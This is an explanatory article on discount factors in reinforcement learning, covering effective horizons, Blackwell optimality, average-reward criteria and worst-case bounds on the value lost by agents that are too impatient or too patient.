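# Wrong discount factors in AI agents and their effect on long-run behaviour and goal stability

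## What a discount factor does in an agent's objective

A discount factor, usually written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of an outcome for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a benefit one step away counts for 90 per cent as much as the same benefit now, and a benefit two steps away counts for 81 per cent. The idea comes from economics and is now part of the objective in most formal models of agents that plan ahead, especially in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

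The discount factor sets how much an agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones. If it doesn't match what the designers want, even a competent agent will strike the wrong balance between near and distant rewards. Goals that change over time are a separate problem, though the two problems are easily confused.

### Agent, reward, policy and value

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has a running example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The agent is the robot's control system, which chooses what to do. Everything else, including the robot's motors, is the environment. At each step the agent observes the current state, such as the battery's charge, and picks an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The robot gets +1 for each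 can and −3 whenever the battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. Economists and philosophers use the word utility for a number that measures how good an outcome is, and in what follows utility plays the same role as reward.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might meet. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy. The value of a policy is the weighted total of reward that the agent can expect from following it, and an optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds. The discount factor does its work in that weighting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent text, gives the standard form, in which R₁ is the reward on the next step, R₂ the one after it, and so on:

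G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Suppose an agent receives rewards of 2, 3 and 10 on the next three steps and nothing afterwards. At γ = 0.9 the discounted sum is 2 + 2.7 + 8.1 = 12.8, and the last reward makes up 63 per cent of it. At γ = 0.5 the sum is 2 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 6, and the last reward makes up 42 per cent. At γ = 0 only the 2 remains, and the agent is myopic, meaning that it gives weight only to the immediate step. At γ = 1 there is no discounting and the total is 15.

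In economics, the discount rate measures impatience, so a higher rate means less weight on the future. Here it means −ln γ, which is about 0.105 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.01 for γ = 0.99. Some machine learning authors call γ itself the "discount rate", so in their usage a higher rate means more weight on the future.

### How far ahead a factor reaches

The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 is hard to grasp intuitively, so it helps to convert γ into a number of steps. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth as much as 1/(1−γ) undiscounted rewards of 1. The half-life, ln 2/(−ln γ), is the delay at which an outcome's weight has halved.

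| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Steps that hold 99% of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

The last column uses the definition of horizon from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which is the number of steps that covers all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight. For a constant γ, that number is log ε/log γ, rounded up. Setting ε to one half gives the half-life again. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) calls the half-life the "effective horizon" and 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon". Hutter notes that by either measure, an agent with γ = 0.95 looks only about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

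Rewards beyond these horizons still count. For factors close to 1, about 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond 1/(1−γ) steps. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has a weight of about 0.0066, so a reward of 1 adds almost nothing to the objective, but a reward of 1,000 adds about 6.6. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) words this carefully, saying that an agent neglects rewards *far* beyond the effective horizon.

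The discount factor γ applies per step, not per unit of time, and a step can be anything from a voltage sent to a motor to a decision about graduate school. With γ = 0.99, an agent that acts every 30 milliseconds has a half-life of about two seconds, while an agent that acts once a day has a half-life of about ten weeks. Anyone who speeds up a robot's control loop without changing γ therefore makes the robot discount future rewards more steeply per second, probably without meaning to.

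The remedy is to fix the factor per unit of real time and raise it to the power of the step length. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a factor of 0.5 per second. For a robot that takes a reading every 30 milliseconds, this becomes 0.5^0.03, or about 0.98 per step. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) makes the same correction for longer steps, replacing γ with γⁿ when an agent repeats each action n times. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) keeps this scaling even in a comparison run that drops the other corrections for step length, to prevent what it calls "unfair shortsightedness".

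Applying the same discount factor to every step misweights future rewards when steps vary in length. De Asis and Sutton simulated a robot servo with a discount factor of 0.25 per second, or about 0.95 per 40-millisecond step, and gave each step a 1 per cent chance of stalling for roughly a second. An agent that applied 0.95 to every step would reduce the weight of later rewards by only 5 per cent for a stall, whereas discounting by real time would reduce it by about 75 per cent.

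### Why discount at all

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, distinguish discount factors that are part of the task from artificial ones. A factor is part of the task when it represents a fact about the world or somebody's preferences. An artificial factor is part of the solution method, added by the designers for their own convenience.

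One clear reason to discount future reward is that the agent may stop running. Suppose that at every step the agent has a probability 1−γ of breaking down or being switched off, whatever it does. The probability that it is still running after t steps is γᵗ, so a reward due then is worth γᵗ times its full value on average. The expected sum of undiscounted rewards until the agent stops therefore equals the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that runs forever. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is then the agent's expected lifetime in steps.

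Interest gives a similar reason to discount. If money grows at a rate i per step, a unit received one step from now is worth 1/(1+i) today, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to interest of about 5.3 per cent per step. More general uncertainty about the future can also justify a lower weight, but a single γ accounts for it crudely, because it discounts certain and doubtful outcomes at the same delay by the same factor.

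A discount factor can also represent caring less about an outcome simply because it comes later. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reserve the term "time preference" for this preference for utility now over utility later. They use "time discounting" more broadly, for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including risk and changing tastes. They find the case for pure time preference weak. Derek Parfit's argument, the most compelling they know, is that a person's psychological connection to their later selves weakens with time, so it can't be irrational to care less about those selves. Only one study had looked for such a link, and it found no relation between people's discount rates and how stable they felt their identity was.

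Discounting is partly a mathematical device for keeping total reward finite. Without it, an endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, and policies with infinite totals can't be ranked by those totals. If each reward is at most 1 and the discount factor γ is below 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). Averaging rewards instead of discounting them doesn't always solve the problem. Hutter describes an agent that may cash in once, at any step k, for a reward of (k−1)/k. Waiting always increases the reward slightly, so an agent that maximises undiscounted reward over an unlimited life waits forever and collects nothing. With γ = 0.9, it cashes in at step 4.

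Discounting also makes the calculation easier. A common method for finding the best policy starts from a guess about the value of every state and improves it in sweeps. Each sweep replaces every state's value with the highest available sum of the immediate reward and γ times the expected value of the next state. This multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting that error to 1 per cent of its starting size therefore takes at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and at most 459 at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 this guarantee no longer holds. Designers who care about the long run are therefore tempted to train with a lower factor than the one they think is right. According to the thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lowering γ generally makes deep reinforcement learning more stable, even when the true objective has no discounting.

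The formula has less authority than its popularity suggests. Economists trace it to a five-page article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson was trying to measure utility and introduced discounting as a by-product. He assumed a constant rate "for simplicity". Near the end of the article, he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people act so as to maximise a discounted total of this kind, and he disavowed any connection between his "utility" and welfare. Economists still adopted the model almost immediately, both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for public policy.

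### What "wrong" can mean

Since γ can stand for so many things, it can be wrong in more than one way.

An agent's discount factor, γ, may not reflect how much its designers, or the people it affects, value the future. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, write γ* for the discount factor that does, and call an agent "impatient" when its γ is lower than γ*. They do not consider agents that are too patient, because they argue that optimising for the long term is hard and real systems will tend to fall short of it. Unless qualified, "discount mismatch" here means a gap between γ and γ*.

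The discount factor used in training can also differ from the one evaluators use to score the agent. Suppose one policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time but takes 100 steps, while another succeeds 80 per cent of the time and takes 10. If success gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, their discounted values at γ = 0.99 are about 0.33 and 0.72, so training favours the quicker policy. An evaluator who counts successes prefers the slower one. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses this bias towards early success and shows that, in episodes of at most H steps, γ ≥ (1−ξ)^(1/H) keeps the distortion below ξ. Keeping it below 1 per cent over 100 steps requires γ of about 0.9999. If every episode is certain to end, designers can set γ to 1.

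Finally, γ can misstate the real chance of termination. A factor of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% chance of termination per step, or an expected life of 100 steps. If the true risk is 0.1% per step, the agent will last 1,000 steps on average, 900 more than γ implies. No constant γ is right when the risk depends on the agent's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models cases in which the probability of termination depends on the costs the agent has accumulated, as when a human may cut a run short.

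A discount factor can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the designers give every year equal weight, and the machine has a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step. Then γ = 0.99 is correct, because it accounts for the risk of failure. But if the agent's model of the environment already includes that risk, an agent that also discounts by 0.99 counts it twice. The agent then behaves as if the factor were about 0.98, which halves its horizon.

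### Constant error and drift

An agent can behave differently at different times without itself changing. The can-collecting robot follows the same policy when it searches for cans in the morning and when it goes to its charger in the afternoon.

An agent's plan is what it would now choose to do in some later situation. The plan should change when the agent learns something new, such as that a corridor is blocked, but it is troubling if the plan changes without any new information. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite the many people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at short delays and shallow at long ones, can produce such reversals. A constant γ can't, because if one outcome comes d steps after another, it always has γᵈ times the weight of the earlier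 one, however far away the two are. This property is called time consistency, and it holds even if γ is the wrong factor.

An agent's goals are what its choices promote, and goal drift is a change in those goals over time. An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.9 when its designers wanted 0.999 has the wrong objective from the first step, but this isn't goal drift, because the error is the same at the millionth step.

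An agent with a fixed wrong discount factor can still lose a lot of reward. If impatience makes it forgo 2 units at every step, it will have lost 2,000 units after 1,000 steps, even though its discount factor has not changed. The losses can also compound, as when an impatient agent skips maintenance and its machine gets worse each year. Tětek and colleagues separate this from drift by measuring the loss afresh at each time, comparing what the agent will achieve from its current state with what it could achieve from that state. On this measure, the worst-case loss of a perfect optimiser with a fixed wrong discount factor does not increase over time, even if the agent can rewrite its own policy. An agent that optimises imperfectly and can rewrite itself has no such guarantee, and its loss may grow exponentially. Because a fixed error can also make an agent's score fall, a falling score is poor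 evidence of drift. It would be better evidence if the agent chose differently when returned to an earlier situation with the same information.

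## How the discount factor decides which behaviour is best

A wrong discount factor does harm only when it changes what the agent does, and often it doesn't. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 after ten steps. The later reward is worth 2γ¹⁰ now, so waiting is better whenever γ is above 2^(−1/10), which is about 0.933. If the correct factor is 0.99, an agent that plans with 0.95 still waits and loses nothing, but an agent that plans with 0.93 takes the reward of 1. The drop from 0.99 to 0.95 is twice as large as the drop from 0.95 to 0.93, but only the smaller drop changes the choice, because it crosses 0.933.

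### A choice that keeps coming back

In that example the agent loses reward once. Now suppose it reaches a fork every ten steps. The steady branch gives a reward of 1 on every step, while the slow branch gives nothing for nine steps and then 20 on the tenth. The discounted value of one round is 1 + γ + … + γ⁹ on the steady branch and 20γ⁹ on the slow branch. The two are equal when γ is about 0.872.

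| γ | Value of 2 after ten steps (against 1 now) | Slow branch for ever | Steady branch for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.81 | 191 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 1.20 | 31.4 | 20 |
| 0.93 | 0.97 | 20.2 | 14.3 |
| 0.88 | 0.56 | 8.77 | 8.33 |
| 0.87 | 0.50 | 7.60 | 7.69 |

An agent with γ = 0.87 takes the steady branch every time and earns 1 per step when it could earn 2. Discounted at 0.87, the slow branch is worth about 1 per cent less than the steady one, so the agent gives up nothing by its own measure. The total shortfall grows by 1 per step, but this reflects a constant error rather than drift, because the agent makes the same comparison at every fork. Measured with γ* = 0.99, the loss is also the same at every fork, at about 91.

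The further away a larger reward is, the higher the discount factor γ must be for pursuing it to be the better choice. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, studies an agent that can either stay where it is and collect a small reward r on every step, or walk H steps for no reward and then collect 1 on every step for ever. Staying is worth r/(1−γ) and walking is worth γᴴ/(1−γ), so walking is better only if γ is above r^(1/H). For r = 0.01, this threshold is about 0.955 when the walk takes 100 steps and 0.9954 when it takes 1,000. Denis remarks that people mostly set γ at around 0.9 and typically give no reason. At γ = 0.9 and r = 0.01, staying is better whenever the walk takes 44 steps or more, even though the reward at the end is a hundred times larger on every step.

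### Closer is not always better

Bringing γ closer to γ* does not always help. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives an example. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal model of states, actions and rewards.) One action gives a reward of 1 immediately. Another gives 6 after one step and −8 after two, so its discounted value is 6γ − 8γ².

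An agent with γ below 0.25 takes the 1 because it discounts the 6 too heavily. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the agent takes the 6 because it still discounts the later cost heavily. Above 0.5, the cost matters enough that the agent takes the 1 again. If the correct factor is 0.9, an agent with γ = 0.2 therefore makes the correct choice. An agent with γ = 0.4 is closer to the correct factor, but it picks an option worth −1.08 at γ = 0.9, which is 2.08 less than the 1 it could have taken.

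Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that the best choice can flip back and forth any number of times as γ rises. Their construction again sets a reward of 1 against a chain of later rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The chain is worth r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …, and with a long enough chain they can choose the rewards so that this polynomial crosses 1 at any list of discount factors. These problems are contrived. A choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later has only one threshold, and every γ on the same side of it as γ* works equally well. But where gains and costs alternate, someone who raises γ a little and sees worse behaviour can't conclude that the old value was closer to γ*.

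### Blackwell optimality and average reward

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the whole range of γ splits into a finite number of segments, each with its own best policy (*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, 2026). This is because the value of a fixed policy from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference in value between two policies. That difference can be zero at only finitely many discount factors, unless the two policies are worth the same at all of them. For every γ, at least one optimal policy assigns a single action to each state, and only finitely many policies do so.

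The last segment runs up to 1, so a policy that is optimal throughout it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal, after the statistician David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite problem has one. Grand-Clément and Petrik call the point above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal the "Blackwell discount factor". Ties can raise this point. In their example, taking the 1 is optimal from γ = 0.5 upwards, but a third action is also worth exactly 1 at γ = 0.75. An agent with that γ could choose the third action, which isn't Blackwell-optimal, so the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75 rather than 0.5.

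The average reward of a policy is its mean reward per step over an unlimited run. At the fork, it is 2 for the slow branch and 1 for the steady one. Every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible average reward, but the reverse doesn't hold, because rewards over any finite period don't affect the average. An agent can waste its first million steps and still achieve the highest possible average. Theorists use a series of tie-breakers to choose between policies with the same average. The first, bias optimality, compares the total amount by which rewards exceed or fall short of the average, and a Blackwell-optimal policy satisfies every tie-breaker in the series.

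Denis argues that Blackwell optimality is the standard people have in mind when they call an agent shortsighted. An agent with γ = 0 may act optimally by its own measure, but people compare it with an agent that looks far enough ahead. That standard suits designers who care about every step equally, but not all designers do. If γ* is 0.9 because the machine has a 10 per cent chance of stopping at each step, then taking 1 now is better than waiting ten steps for 2, and the Blackwell-optimal policy is too patient.

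### How close to 1 is close enough

The discount factor an agent needs for waiting to be the better choice depends on the problem. If a reward doubles after d steps, γ must exceed 2^(−1/d), which is 0.933 for ten steps, 0.9931 for a hundred and 0.9993 for a thousand. An agent therefore won't wait for a doubled reward that lies beyond its half-life, the number of steps over which discounting halves a reward's value. For any γ below 1, a long enough delay will make the agent take the smaller reward. Hutter makes the same point with games, where a horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but certainly not for chess.

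Learning problems have the same difficulty. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines whose payouts it doesn't know. Trying the less promising machine gives up some expected reward now and may lead to better choices later, but with γ below 1 the later gains have limited total weight. Hutter cites results showing that, for any γ below 1, even an agent that reasons perfectly from its evidence can settle permanently on the worse machine.

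The threshold depends on the gap between the rewards as well as the delay. An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and 1.001 on the next step should wait only if its discount factor is above about 0.999. Because the gap can be arbitrarily small, there is no general limit on the Blackwell discount factor unless we restrict how finely rewards and probabilities can vary.

With that restriction, mathematicians can calculate a γ that is certain to be high enough. Grand-Clément and Petrik use the fact that the Blackwell discount factor is at or below a root of a certain polynomial that also has a root at 1. Two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients must be some minimum distance apart, which depends on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the denominators of the probabilities. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) tightened the resulting bound on γ in *Thresholds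 for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) tightened it again in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which gives much smaller polynomials.

For a problem with ten states, rewards of −1, 0 or 1, and probabilities that are multiples of one half, the 2023 formula guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy only if the effective horizon is about 10²⁶⁸ steps. The 2025 formula reduces this to about 5 × 10¹⁵ steps, and the 2026 formula to about 946,000.

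Some problems of this size need a long horizon. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which the agent can do nothing and get a reward of 0, or gamble and get 1. If nine coin flips in a row go badly after a gamble, the agent enters a state where it gets −1 per step forever. This happens with probability 1 in 512 per gamble, so an agent that keeps gambling is sure to end up there eventually. Refusing to gamble is Blackwell-optimal, but an agent refuses only if its effective horizon is above about 520 steps. If each of the nine events has a probability of one in ten instead of one half, the horizon needed is about a billion steps. When there is a small risk of permanent loss, a γ that seems very high can therefore still be far too low.

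Randomness in the outcomes of actions greatly affects the sufficient horizon. If each action has only one possible outcome and only the long-run average reward matters, the 2026 paper's formula gives a sufficient horizon of about 660 steps for ten states with the same rewards.

These formulas help only people who already know the number of states and the exact form of the probabilities. An agent that has to learn about its environment doesn't know how long its actions take to have consequences. In an infinite problem, there may be no discount factor above which the best behaviour stops changing. In Hutter's example of an agent that can collect a reward only once, the best time to collect it moves from step 4 at γ = 0.9 to step 32 at γ = 0.999, and it keeps getting later as γ approaches 1.

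### Whether to discount in tasks that never end

If no γ below 1 is safe for every task, one response is to stop discounting. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue for this in continuing tasks, which have no natural end, such as routing internet traffic or controlling a data centre's temperature. Their argument depends on function approximation, which uses a compact formula such as a neural network instead of a table with an entry for every state.

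The usual definition says that a policy is optimal if it does at least as well as every other policy from every state. With a full table, such a policy always exists. A network of limited size can't represent every policy, and usually can't represent the optimal one. Among the policies it can represent, one will do better from some states and worse from others, so generally none is best under this definition. To choose between them, designers need a single score for each policy.

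One way to score a policy is by its discounted value from the starting state. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much importance to the early part of the agent's life, and that the agent may never return to its starting state. Another way is to average the discounted value over all states, weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends there. The discount factor γ then has no effect on how policies rank. If the expected reward at a typical moment is r̄, it is also r̄ on every later step, so the discounted total is r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …), or r̄/(1−γ). Every policy's score is therefore its average reward multiplied by the same constant.

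At γ = 0.8, an agent at the fork values the steady branch at 5 and the slow branch at about 3, so it takes the steady one. Averaged over all ten positions in a round, however, the discounted value is 10 for the slow branch and 5 for the steady one. The agent goes wrong because it always chooses at the point furthest from the reward of 20. Naik and colleagues use a similar example, with a reward of 1 at once or 2 after five steps, to warn against assuming that common algorithms maximise average reward regardless of γ. These algorithms pick whichever action has the highest discounted value in the current state, so changing γ changes the problem they solve.

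Letting γ approach 1 would give the right answer in theory, since the limiting policy is Blackwell-optimal. Naik and colleagues argue that nobody knows in advance how close to 1 γ must be, and that most algorithms become unstable as it gets closer. They recommend algorithms that maximise average reward directly, without a discount factor.

The paper's title is stronger than its argument supports. Designers can rank any set of policies by a single score, the discounted value from the starting state. This score favours the early part of the agent's life, which is what designers want if they prefer earlier rewards, or if the agent has a probability 1−γ of stopping at each step. The paper's objection is strong when the discounting is artificial and the designers care about the whole run.

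A drawback of average reward, Grand-Clément and Petrik point out, is that it can jump when the policy changes only slightly. Suppose an agent is in a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, next to a room that gives no reward and has no way out. If the agent never leaves the first room, its average reward is 1. If it wanders out with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step, its average reward is 0. At γ = 0.99, the two policies have discounted values of 100 and about 99. Methods that improve a policy through small adjustments work poorly with such jumps. Researchers usually avoid them by assuming, for instance, that the agent can get back to any state it leaves. Hutter notes that this assumption fails in the real world, since a robot or a person who loses an arm can't undo the loss.

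### Letting the horizon grow

Hutter proposes keeping discounting but letting the agent look further ahead as it gets older. He weights each reward by its date instead of its delay. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), then half of the weight remaining at step k falls within the next k steps, so the agent's half-life equals its age and nobody has to choose a fixed time scale in advance.

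Hutter proves that if the average reward and the normalised discounted value both converge over time, they converge to the same limit. The normalised value at each step is the discounted value divided by the total weight remaining. The result holds for any bounded sequence of rewards and any discount weights that never increase and have a finite total.

The condition about limits matters for a reward sequence of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average reward settles at one half, and so does the discounted value under Hutter's growing horizon. With a constant γ, the discounted value never settles, because the runs eventually become much longer than the agent's horizon. The value is then close to its maximum at the start of a run of 1s and close to zero at the start of a run of 0s.

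The choice of discount factor can still do harm, because the theorem compares two ways of scoring the same stream of rewards, and agents with different discount factors may choose different streams. An agent that always takes the steady branch scores 1 on both measures but earns half of what it could.

A growing horizon also makes learning harder. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) asks whether an agent that starts with no knowledge can learn to act optimally, on average over time, in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent exists in theory if γ is constant, although no computer could run it, but none exists if the weights are 1/(k(k+1)). The further ahead an agent looks, the longer it must persist with an unpromising action before it can rule out a large reward at the end. When its horizon is as long as its past, these trials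 take up too much of its time.

### What a higher factor costs

Raising a constant γ causes a milder form of the same problem. Planning time grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon, as the earlier count of sweeps suggests. For some methods that learn from experience, according to Allamigeon and colleagues, the amount of experience needed grows with the cube of the horizon, so moving from 0.99 to 0.999 requires about a thousand times as much. Planners can avoid the extra time by using linear programming, a general technique for optimising under constraints. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that its running time depends on the number of digits in 1−γ, not on how small it is. Even an extreme discount factor may therefore be practical for a small problem with known rules, but agents that have to learn from experience have no such shortcut.

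A higher γ also makes estimation harder, because the values grow while the differences between them may not. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for ever and loses one step's reward if it makes a mistake. At γ = 0.99 it has to tell 100 from 99, and at γ = 0.999 it has to tell 1,000 from 999. The difference in value between the best action and the next best is called the action gap. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) observes that raising γ towards 1 works best when action gaps are large, and that function approximation may fail when they collapse over long horizons.

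Function approximation also causes problems for average-reward methods. *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs* (2021) explains that when a network adjusts its estimate for one state, it also shifts its estimates for similar states, which can break the guarantee that each update improves the policy. The paper described designing deep learning algorithms for average reward as still an open problem.

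Even a high enough γ may not produce the right behaviour. Denis shows that a solution can be accurate to within any chosen tolerance and still have the wrong long-run average reward. In the 1,000-step walk, the agent receives 0.01 per step for staying put and 1 per step at the far end. At γ = 0.996, above the threshold, walking is worth about 4.5 and staying is worth 2.5. The highest value in the problem is 250, so an error of 1 per cent of that is larger than the difference between the two choices. An agent whose estimates are that accurate can still stay put and receive a hundredth of the long-run average reward it could get by walking.

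## How much value a wrong discount factor can cost

An agent can also lose most of the available value without any estimation error, by planning optimally for the wrong discount factor. Tětek and colleagues calculate the most that an impatient agent can lose this way, with value discounted at γ*. They assume that utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the total discounted utility is at most 1/(1−γ*), or 100 for γ* = 0.99.

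### The worst case for an impatient agent

The proof compares the best plan under γ* with the agent's plan, which is best under γ, from the same starting point. Let Δₜ be the expected utility of the first plan at step t minus that of the agent's plan. Each Δₜ lies between −1 and 1 and is negative at steps where the agent's plan has higher expected utility.

The agent's loss is the sum of all the Δₜ, each weighted by (γ*)ᵗ⁻¹. If we weight them by γᵗ⁻¹ instead, the sum can't be above zero, because the agent would have preferred the other plan if it were. To find the worst case, we therefore only need to know which values of Δₜ the environment allows, and choose the ones that make the first sum as large as possible while keeping the second at or below zero.

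Tětek and colleagues solve this with an exchange argument. They raise Δⱼ at a later step j by a small amount ε and lower Δᵢ at an earlier step i by γ^(j−i) times ε. The agent does a little better early and a little worse late, and the two changes cancel out under its own discount factor γ. Under γ*, the later change counts for more, so the loss grows. With γ = 0.9, γ* = 0.99 and a gap of ten steps, the agent would give up 1 unit later for 0.35 units now. Under γ*, that later unit is worth 0.90 now, so the trade loses about 0.56.

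Each such trade increases the loss, and the trades continue until no more are possible. At that point Δₜ is −1 at every early step and 1 at every late step, with at most one step in between. The agent is as far ahead as possible up to some moment and as far behind as possible afterwards. The γ-weighted sum must be zero, since any slack would allow a larger loss. The steps before the switch therefore carry half the total weight under γ, so the switch comes at the half-life of γ, which is −1/lg γ steps (lg is the base-2 logarithm).

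For γ = 0.9 the half-life is 6.6 steps, and the worst case is a choice between two plans. The early plan gives a reward of 1 on each of the first six steps, about 0.18 on the seventh, and nothing after that. The late plan gives nothing for seven steps and then 1 on every step after that. At γ = 0.9 both plans are worth 4.78, so the agent may pick the early one, and a tiny bonus added to that plan would guarantee it. At the correct discount factor, γ* = 0.99, the early plan is worth 6.0 and the late plan 93.2, so an agent that picks the early plan loses 87 out of a possible 100.

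### The size of the loss

If k is the half-life of γ rounded up to a whole number of steps, the exact bound is:

maximum loss = ((γ*)ᵏ + (γ*)ᵏ⁻¹ − 1)/(1−γ*) − (γ*)ᵏ⁻¹ × (γᵏ + γᵏ⁻¹ − 1)/(γᵏ⁻¹(1−γ))

When γ = γ*, the two terms cancel and the loss is zero. For γ close to 1, the paper approximates the loss as (2(γ*)^(1/lg γ) − 1)/(1−γ*), but the exponent has the wrong sign. Under the printed formula, an agent with the correct factor would lose three times the maximum possible loss. The exponent should be −1/lg γ, which makes this loss zero.

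The corrected approximation has a simpler form, which is a derivation from the proof and doesn't appear in the paper. The term (γ*)^(−1/lg γ) is the weight that γ* gives to an outcome at the agent's half-life. It equals 2^(−r), where r = ln γ*/ln γ. Dividing the loss by the maximum, 1/(1−γ*), gives:

share of the maximum lost ≈ 2^(1−r) − 1

The ratio r is the agent's half-life divided by the correct half-life, so r = 0.5 means the agent looks half as far ahead as it should. The formula is exact when the agent's half-life is a whole number of steps. It is slightly too high for very impatient agents. With γ* = 0.99, it approaches 100 per cent as γ falls to 0, while the exact bound for a myopic agent is 99 per cent.

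| Agent's γ | Correct γ* | r | Largest share lost | Older bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.095 | 87% | 90% |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.497 | 42% | 50% |
| 0.989 | 0.99 | 0.909 | 6.5% | 9.1% |

An error of only 0.01 in γ halves the agent's horizon here and can lose it 42 per cent of the maximum value. Because only the ratio of half-lives, r, matters, an agent that uses 0.99 where 0.999 is correct can lose about as much as one that uses 0.9 where 0.99 is correct. For small mismatches the share lost is at most about 0.69(1−r), so an agent whose half-life is 1 per cent too short can lose about 0.7 per cent.

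The guarantee disappears for designers who care almost equally about every step. As γ* approaches 1, r approaches 0 for any fixed γ, and the possible loss approaches 100 per cent. Dewanto and Gallagher ask whether it is ethical to run a policy forever when a misspecified criterion has made it suboptimal.

The older bound in the table, (γ*−γ)/(1−γ) as a share of the maximum, comes from Petrik and Scherrer's *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (2008). *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) uses the same expression for the part of an agent's loss that comes from the discount factor alone. This bound is looser because it measures a slightly different quantity, the gap between the best achievable value counted with γ* and the best counted with γ. If every plan gives a reward of 1 on every step, those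 values are 100 and 10 for factors of 0.99 and 0.9. The gap is 90, even though the agent can't make a bad choice.

### An agent that is too patient

The same method covers an agent whose γ is higher than γ*, with the exchange argument running in reverse. The worst case has the agent falling behind at every early step and getting ahead at every late one, again with the switch at the half-life of γ. The ratio r is now above 1, and the same steps give another formula that isn't in the paper:

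share of the maximum lost ≈ 1 − 2^(1−r)

An agent with γ = 0.99 can lose 6.7 per cent of the value if the correct factor is 0.989, 50 per cent if it is 0.98 and 99.9 per cent if it is 0.9. In the last case, the agent may wait 69 steps for its rewards to begin, and by then the correct factor gives an outcome less than a thousandth of its original weight. Hutter's agent that waits for ever and collects nothing is the extreme case.

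For the same ratio between the two half-lives, an agent that is too patient can therefore lose a larger share of the maximum value than one that is too impatient. But the maximum depends on γ*. When γ* = 0.9, it is 10, so an overly patient agent can lose at most 10 units, while an impatient agent can lose 87 when γ* = 0.99.

Designers who aren't sure of γ* can weigh the two formulas against each other. Climate economists face the same problem, because they disagree about how much future generations should count. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) defines a policy's regret, for a given discount rate and climate model, as its cost minus the cost of the best policy for that rate and model. The paper's method then selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

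Suppose γ* might be either 0.9 or 0.99, and designers want to minimise the largest share of value they could lose. The best compromise is γ ≈ 0.961, which can still lose 68 per cent in either case. This figure is so high because it is the worst case across every conceivable environment. The climate paper considers only a given set of models, and regret over such a set can be much smaller.

### How far ordinary losses fall short of the worst case

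A perfect optimiser cannot lose more than the bound in any environment, but the bound doesn't measure how much an agent loses in a typical one. The worst case depends on a single irreversible choice with almost all the value at stake. If the late plan stayed available in the example with γ = 0.9, the agent would take the early rewards, start the late plan on the eighth step, and end up with 92.9 instead of 93.2.

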